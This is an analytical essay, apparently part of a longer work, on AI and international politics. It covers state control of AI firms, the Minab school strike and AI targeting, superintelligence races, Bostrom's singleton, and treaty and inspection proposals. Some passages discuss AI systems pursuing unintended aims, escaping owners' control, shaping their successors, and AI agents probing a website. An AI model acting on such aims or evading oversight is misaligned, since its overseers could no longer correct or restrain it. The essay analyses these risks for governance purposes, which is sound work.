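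Herz forecast that the territorial state would decline, then later withdrew the forecast. The events of 2026 partly repeat that pattern. Private companies seemed to have taken over a decisive technology, but the government could still command the people who owned it. Herz did not withdraw his point that states could no longer protect their people, and a similar problem remains here. Washington showed that it could control an American company, but controlling the technology is much harder. Switching off Fable 5 did nothing about Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws.

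Other governments had even less control. Their citizens lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision those governments had no say in. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A country that depends on American models now has to worry about American officials as well as American companies.

Realists therefore don't need to replace states with companies in their theory, but they do need to stop assuming that a government knows and directs everything its country can do. American officials learned of the supposed danger from Amazon's research, and they will test Anthropic's models partly with Anthropic's staff and computers. The state's recovery of control also brings a problem that Deudney noticed with nuclear weapons, which made governments more secretive and less accountable. Conner warns that officials could secretly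 give one political party early access to the best models before an election.

### What would make an AI system an actor

What a tool does depends only on what its user wants and how well it works, while an actor's behaviour also depends on its own aims. In international politics, an AI system would count as an actor, whether or not it was conscious, if it kept pursuing aims its owner had not chosen and had enough money, computing power or weapons to continue when people tried to stop it. Governments would then have to bargain with the system or deter it, because an agreement with its owner would no longer settle what it did.

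Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, compares the control of AI with the control of armies, companies and political parties, which societies create and sometimes lose control of. An army is its government's instrument until the generals stop obeying, and after a coup foreign governments have to deal with the generals. Dafoe expects the problems of controlling AI and controlling these organisations to become entangled, because AI will also make some of the organisations more powerful.

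Present systems do not meet the definition. The AI agents that probed Epoch AI's website did something hostile, but nobody has shown that they had lasting aims. In June, officials and companies decided what would happen to Fable 5, and the model could not affect the outcome. But an AI system could gain influence before anyone notices that it has unintended aims. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). A model in that role with unintended aims would be well placed to shape its successor.

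### Should people hand over decisions?

People could also deliberately make AI systems actors by giving them authority. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, which is that people should drive less if the cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. Once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, they argue, more people would die if humans insisted on making the decisions. Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and now leads AI at Meta, publicly opposed such a "handover", as did Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

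Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused his rivals of using human control as a slogan without changing what they build, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In February he had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made them worse.

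Amodei's distinction works for a car, whose passenger still chooses the destination, but less well for a weapon that selects its own targets, because choosing whom to kill is both a task and one of the gravest decisions a government can make. Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The security dilemma Herz described could thus lead each government to give up some control for fear of a faster rival, and people could lose a great deal of authority without ever voting to give it up.

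Keeping people in charge can also do harm. If doctors misdiagnosed 5 patients in 100 and an AI system only 2, requiring doctors to decide would mean 3 more misdiagnoses per 100 patients. But showing that the system is better depends on having enough similar cases. The argument for handing over decisions is weakest for great-power war, where the stakes are highest, because such wars are too rare for anyone to establish that an AI system decides better than a president when to fight one.

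In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. A company might blame its model for an injury, much as a parent company can avoid liability by using a subsidiary with no money. Defenders of personhood can answer that the law already treats companies as persons, and that this often makes responsibility clearer, because victims can sue one organisation instead of thousands of shareholders. An AI system with its own insurance could also compensate victims. Property would give a system with its own aims something to lose, which could make deterrence possible. But present systems have only the assets that people give them, and a system able to escape its owner might also ignore a court. The Pope has the better argument for now, because courts can still hold the owners responsible.

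### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg later reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline mentions only one of the causes, AI.

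Bloomberg also reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Both statements could be true, because software that works correctly can still recommend a school if its data list the building as a military site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

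The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had put off reviewing the intelligence. Outsiders therefore do not know what the person who approved the strike saw, or how much time they had to check it.

A person's approval is a safeguard only if that person has a fair chance of discovering a mistake, and that takes time. Maven reportedly helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had less than half an hour per target. If only 5 in every 1,000 recommendations were wrong, an officer who had seen hundreds of good ones would have little reason to suspect the next.

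The officer is responsible for whatever he or she could reasonably have checked. Commanders are responsible if they set a pace that made checking impossible, and so are officials who cut the staff meant to protect civilians. Palantir would share the blame if it knew of a weakness and did not warn its customer. One person's guilt does not shrink because others were careless too, and nobody can escape blame by pointing to the software, which may have helped cause the deaths but cannot be held responsible for them.

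Militaries made mistakes like this before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials had mistaken its location. Within about six weeks the US government gave China an explanation, which China did not accept, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Nine months after the Minab strike, the US government has not given a comparable account. So far, secrecy seems to be a bigger reason than software that no one has been held responsible for the strike.

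US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. That could help if the verifying system has better information than the first system. If both rely on the same old satellite images, the verifying system will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

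### Risking everyone for one country

Building superintelligence could endanger people in every country, even in peacetime. A government that built it anyway might appeal to reason of state, claiming that its nation's survival required the risk.

A hypothetical country of 340 million people could race to superintelligence. Racing carries a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth, but cuts the chance that a rival dominates the country from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. For its own citizens, the gamble makes sense if domination would be more than a third as bad as extinction. But the expected number of deaths is about 410 million, including about 393 million foreigners. Morgenthau excused evil that a government does for the people in its care, but that does not give any government the authority to gamble with the lives of nearly 8 billion others, who cannot vote it out.

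Nuclear states already impose a risk of famine on everyone, but this is an imperfect precedent for supporters of an AI race to cite. Nuclear weapons would cause a famine only if somebody used them, while superintelligence might escape control during ordinary development, without anyone deciding to attack.

The best defence of racing is that if a careless rival is certain to build superintelligence, a more careful country might make everyone safer by building it first. This argument appeals to the good of humanity rather than to reason of state. A government making it would have to show that its rival is racing, that its own project is safer, and that its haste will not make the rival hurry. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet seem determined to race, which makes the first of these hard to show.

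For reason of state to justify an act, the danger to the nation must also be real. If Weisiger and Fearon are right that the threat of nuclear retaliation would still deter a rival with AGI, neither the United States nor China needs to race to survive. If they are wrong, the argument that racing is necessary becomes stronger, but so does the case against it, because a system that could disarm a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control.

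A company has a much weaker excuse than a government, since it has no nation to protect and its bankruptcy would not endanger one. Castro notes that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether some of their internal models could ever be released safely. If the companies continue developing such models because a competitor would otherwise overtake them, they are asking everyone else to bear a risk for the sake of a business. A government could claim that national survival requires such a project, but it would then be responsible for the decision and would owe the public an explanation.

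## International control or a single world authority for AI

If a single AI project could endanger everyone, a government cannot protect its people by regulating only domestic companies. Someone would have to restrain every such project, wherever it was. Morgenthau argued for a world state on much the same grounds. People who work on AI mostly know this argument through two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

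### The singleton and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to control matters such as taxes and the division of territory, and to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would qualify. A moral code might also qualify if its followers could enforce it on everyone else.

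The argument for a singleton is that it could stop arms races and other contests that leave everybody worse off. The argument against it is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a state ruins itself today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries can be models for reform. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours to provide these remedies. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to nation states, a trend Wendt also cites.

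In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, like nuclear weapons. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. His argument runs as follows:

1. If technology keeps developing, people may at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions.
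2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop small groups inside their borders, no authority can reliably make states cooperate on vital interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
3. Nobody can realistically halt all invention or make everyone peaceful.
4. General protection would therefore require far stronger policing within states and far stronger governance above them.

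He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He claims that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it, there would be about 8,000 users worldwide. He estimates that halving their number would cut the overall risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because for many such weapons a handful of users would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. At $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom does not recommend building it, and says there are weighty arguments on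 both sides.

Another of his examples is closer to an AI race. Suppose the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Hitler would not wait.

Craig's case for a nuclear world state shares several premises with Bostrom's argument: no present authority can restrain states, nobody can disinvent a dangerous technology, and luck will eventually run out. But Craig's world state would have to disarm nine governments, whereas Bostrom's authorities might have to watch 8 billion people. Bostrom also allows for a disaster nobody intended. Morgenthau knew what a hydrogen bomb did, while the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns inventions nobody has made yet, so it cannot show that AI is a black ball. The economist Robin Hanson,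 in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Zaidi and Dafoe on the Baruch Plan

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) looked for lessons in the failed attempt to control atomic energy after 1945. They were struck that a plan which would normally have seemed naive became the official policy of the only country with the bomb. Realists backed it too, and Zaidi and Dafoe think such support may be crucial. But many of these backers, including Baruch, wanted a deal only if the United States gave up nothing important, and they dropped the idea once Moscow refused.

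Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, partly because neither side could safely go first. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue. A joke in wartime Washington held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Such overconfidence also reduced American interest in a deal.

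They are careful about applying a single case to AI, and one difference they list is especially discouraging. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state has a second-strike capability, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. However, they also suggest that equal power might have made a symmetrical bargain easier in 1946. The gap between the United States and China in AI is much smaller than the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union in atomic weapons was that year, so this condition is closer to being met now.

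### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

Inspectors would count chips and computation. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building.

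Limits on computation alone would become less effective over time, because better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability about threefold each year. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week. The table applies these figures to a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations when the treaty begins.

| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | Treatment under the treaty |
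|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | About 2 years | At the legal limit |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 8 months | Needs approval |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 26 days | Needs approval |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | About 3 days | Unrestricted |

For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. That may be feasible while the leading companies employ only about 5,000 of them. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that AI will automate much of this research, and inspectors would learn less from interviewing people who no longer do the work.

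A technical body would run the inspections under a council with two initial members, the United States and China, each holding a veto. The council could order a surprise inspection with 24 hours' notice, but either member could block a search of its own territory. This resembles the dispute over the veto in Baruch's plan. Wallace argued in 1946 that if a great power breaks the treaty, the others are free to act whatever the voting rules are, and the same applies here. The draft makes this explicit by allowing any member, if sanctions fail, to sabotage or bomb a project when it has credible evidence that the project is heading for superintelligence. The other members promise not to retaliate.

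Enforcement would therefore rest on the same kind of threat as MAIM. The treaty would improve on MAIM by replacing a guess about a rival's intentions with numbers that both sides had accepted in advance. Bombing a nuclear power would still be dangerous, and a state that had promised not to retaliate might do so anyway once it was attacked.

Finding hidden chips is probably the weakest part of the scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that detecting hidden chips would fail first as dangerous AI came to need less computing. Inspectors could track new chips, because so few companies make them, and could cut the power to chips in monitored buildings. But satellites reliably spot only data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, over 600 times the treaty's limit. Epoch AI had used public sources to locate buildings holding just 15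 per cent of the world's 20 million leading AI chips. Spies and whistleblowers would find more, though nobody knows how many.

The draft is also a little out of date. Scher and his colleagues warned that once AI could do much of the work of developing AI, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Claude already does much of the AI development work at Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would probably need to include monitoring of use, which is harder.

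### An inspection agency and a joint project

An inspection agency would let AI development continue under supervision. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes one such plan, Robinson's (2025) proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Under this plan, the United Nations would convene the agency, and the United States and China would negotiate its beginnings by 2028. The paper also notes that many others have proposed agencies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

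Such an agency's inspectors would visit data centres, check the chips against a register, and compare the owners' declarations with what the machines were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today, although it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. But counting chips does not reveal what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, whereas judging an AI system may take an examiner as capable as the system.

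No instrument yet gives inspectors as clear a reading of an AI model's weights as neutron detectors gave of missiles under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. Inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

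If the agency detected cheating, it could publish its findings and refer the case to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does. Governments would have to enforce the rules, and any permanent member could still veto action by the Council.

Under a joint project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, countries would build the most advanced systems together and forbid anyone to build them elsewhere. This proposal most closely resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal report, under which an international agency would have owned the dangerous plants. Scher and colleagues would accept a globally monitored project as one of the conditions for eventually lifting their proposed ban. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) starts from a national project that would leave open the option of an international agreement, and recommends that a US government laboratory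 develop ways to verify such an agreement.

Inspectors would have to look for large groups of chips outside the project and guard the models inside it. Member governments would enforce the rules, since the project would have no army. A member could cheat by running its own secret project, which the others might punish with sanctions or by cutting off its access. It could also steal the shared model, and no penalty would get the copy back.

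### Loyalty, domination and tyranny

Niebuhr thought that peoples unite against a common enemy but not out of fear of one another. This objection applies only partly to the treaty, because an AI system beyond anyone's control would threaten both Americans and Chinese, giving them the common enemy that the nuclear age lacked. But it would unite them only if their leaders believed the threat was real. If the leaders mainly fear each other's AI, Niebuhr's objection applies in full. The treaty also relies on whistleblowers to report their own governments to foreigners. It offers them and their families asylum, but many people would regard such a report as treason.

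An inspection agency needs less loyalty, since governments that distrust each other have admitted IAEA inspectors for decades in return for keeping the right to refuse the most intrusive inspections. A joint project needs the most loyalty, because its members would have to share their best AI methods and agree on whose orders the finished system should obey. CERN brought together scientists from countries that had recently been at war, but particle physics gave none of those countries a military advantage.

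Soviet leaders suspected that the United States would control Baruch's agency. The treaty openly gives control to the United States and China, which could amend it without other countries' consent. Its defenders can reply that two rivals with vetoes will restrain each other, and that no agreement could work without both countries. That should reassure China more than India, which would have to obey limits it had no vote on and could face attack if it refused to join. An inspection agency would carry the risk that great powers would act on its findings only when it suited them.

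The country hosting a joint AI project might seize its data centres. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants planned to spread their nuclear plants among the member countries, but doing the same with data centres would help less, because a thief needs only one copy of the model. Scher and colleagues suggest using chips that stop working unless several governments renew the licence, as a safeguard against countries leaving their proposed treaty. A joint project could use such chips too, and a stolen model would then be of little use to a thief who had no hardware that works without a licence.

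They concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects such a system to obey, although their own main fear is that it would not. A better defence is that the treaty's inspectors would monitor only data centres and a few thousand specialists. That defence works only while dangerous AI needs many chips. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor home computers, but if dangerous AI came to need only ordinary computers, their treaty would fail without something like Bostrom's panopticon.

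An inspection agency that cannot enter buildings by force is unlikely to become tyrannical. A joint project is the most worrying arrangement, because whoever took over its management would control the world's only superintelligence.

AI could also make a bad authority impossible to remove. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. An authority with sufficiently capable AI could do without most of them, and Bostrom warned that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent. If a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, it has a 50 per cent chance of falling within about 34 years. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.01 per cent, that period would grow to almost 7,000 years. Deudney hoped to keep a world authority harmless by denying it a large army, but an authority with advanced AI might not need one.

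The treaty gives some protection against this danger because it forbids the technology that would make its rulers impossible to remove. Its weakness is that leaving is nearly impossible, even if the council is bad. A country may withdraw after a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of chips, and it can still be attacked if it resumes forbidden work. These rules fit the treaty's purpose, since a single country escaping its limits might be fatal.

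### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI at the White House on 24 September 2026, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Axios reported that the US government had announced a regular dialogue on AI.

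Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for guardrails, but gave no details. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

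The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither side has explained how such an agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

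Neither government has published a signed agreement that limits AI training, chips or weapons. The dialogue and the safety channel are announced plans, and the guardrails and the rule on military decisions have so far been stated only orally. By contrast, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum for their hotline in 1963, though it did not limit any missiles. The safety channel could still be useful in the same way as the hotline, by helping each government check whether an alarming event was an accident.

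That November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a post on LessWrong. The essay does not commit the government to any policy, and China, which is behind in AI, would gain from slowing the leader, as the Soviet Union would have gained in 1946 if the United States had destroyed its own bombs first. But Zaidi and Dafoe found that people can support international control for very different reasons, and the Chinese government may sincerely fear the risks while also seeing an advantage in control.

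### Would the choice be world government or catastrophe?

This has been a false choice for nuclear weapons so far, because deterrence, scarce bomb material and partial agreements have been enough, perhaps with some luck. Scarce chips now give governments a similar opportunity with AI. As long as the most dangerous work needs huge data centres, an agreement between the United States and China, with inspections and pressure on a few other countries, could restrain most of that work.

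The choice would become much more real if a single dangerous AI could kill everyone, building one took only a few ordinary computers, and nobody had found a defence. Suppose each group able to build such a system had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of doing so undetected. The chance that at least one group succeeded within ten years would be about 9 per cent with nine groups and about 86 per cent with 200. Retaliation would not help, because there might be no survivors to carry it out.

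Even then, governments might police their own territory to a common standard and use force against any country that refused. Deudney could call this negarchy, because no single ruler would be in charge. Craig would say that a body able to search every building in Russia or the United States was effectively a world state, and in this case he would be close to right.

Whether these conditions are met depends partly on what governments do beforehand. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, which could keep the third condition from being met. But if the computing needed for the same work keeps falling threefold a year, a limit that inspectors can enforce at 10,000 chips today would have to drop to about 40 in five years to cover that work.
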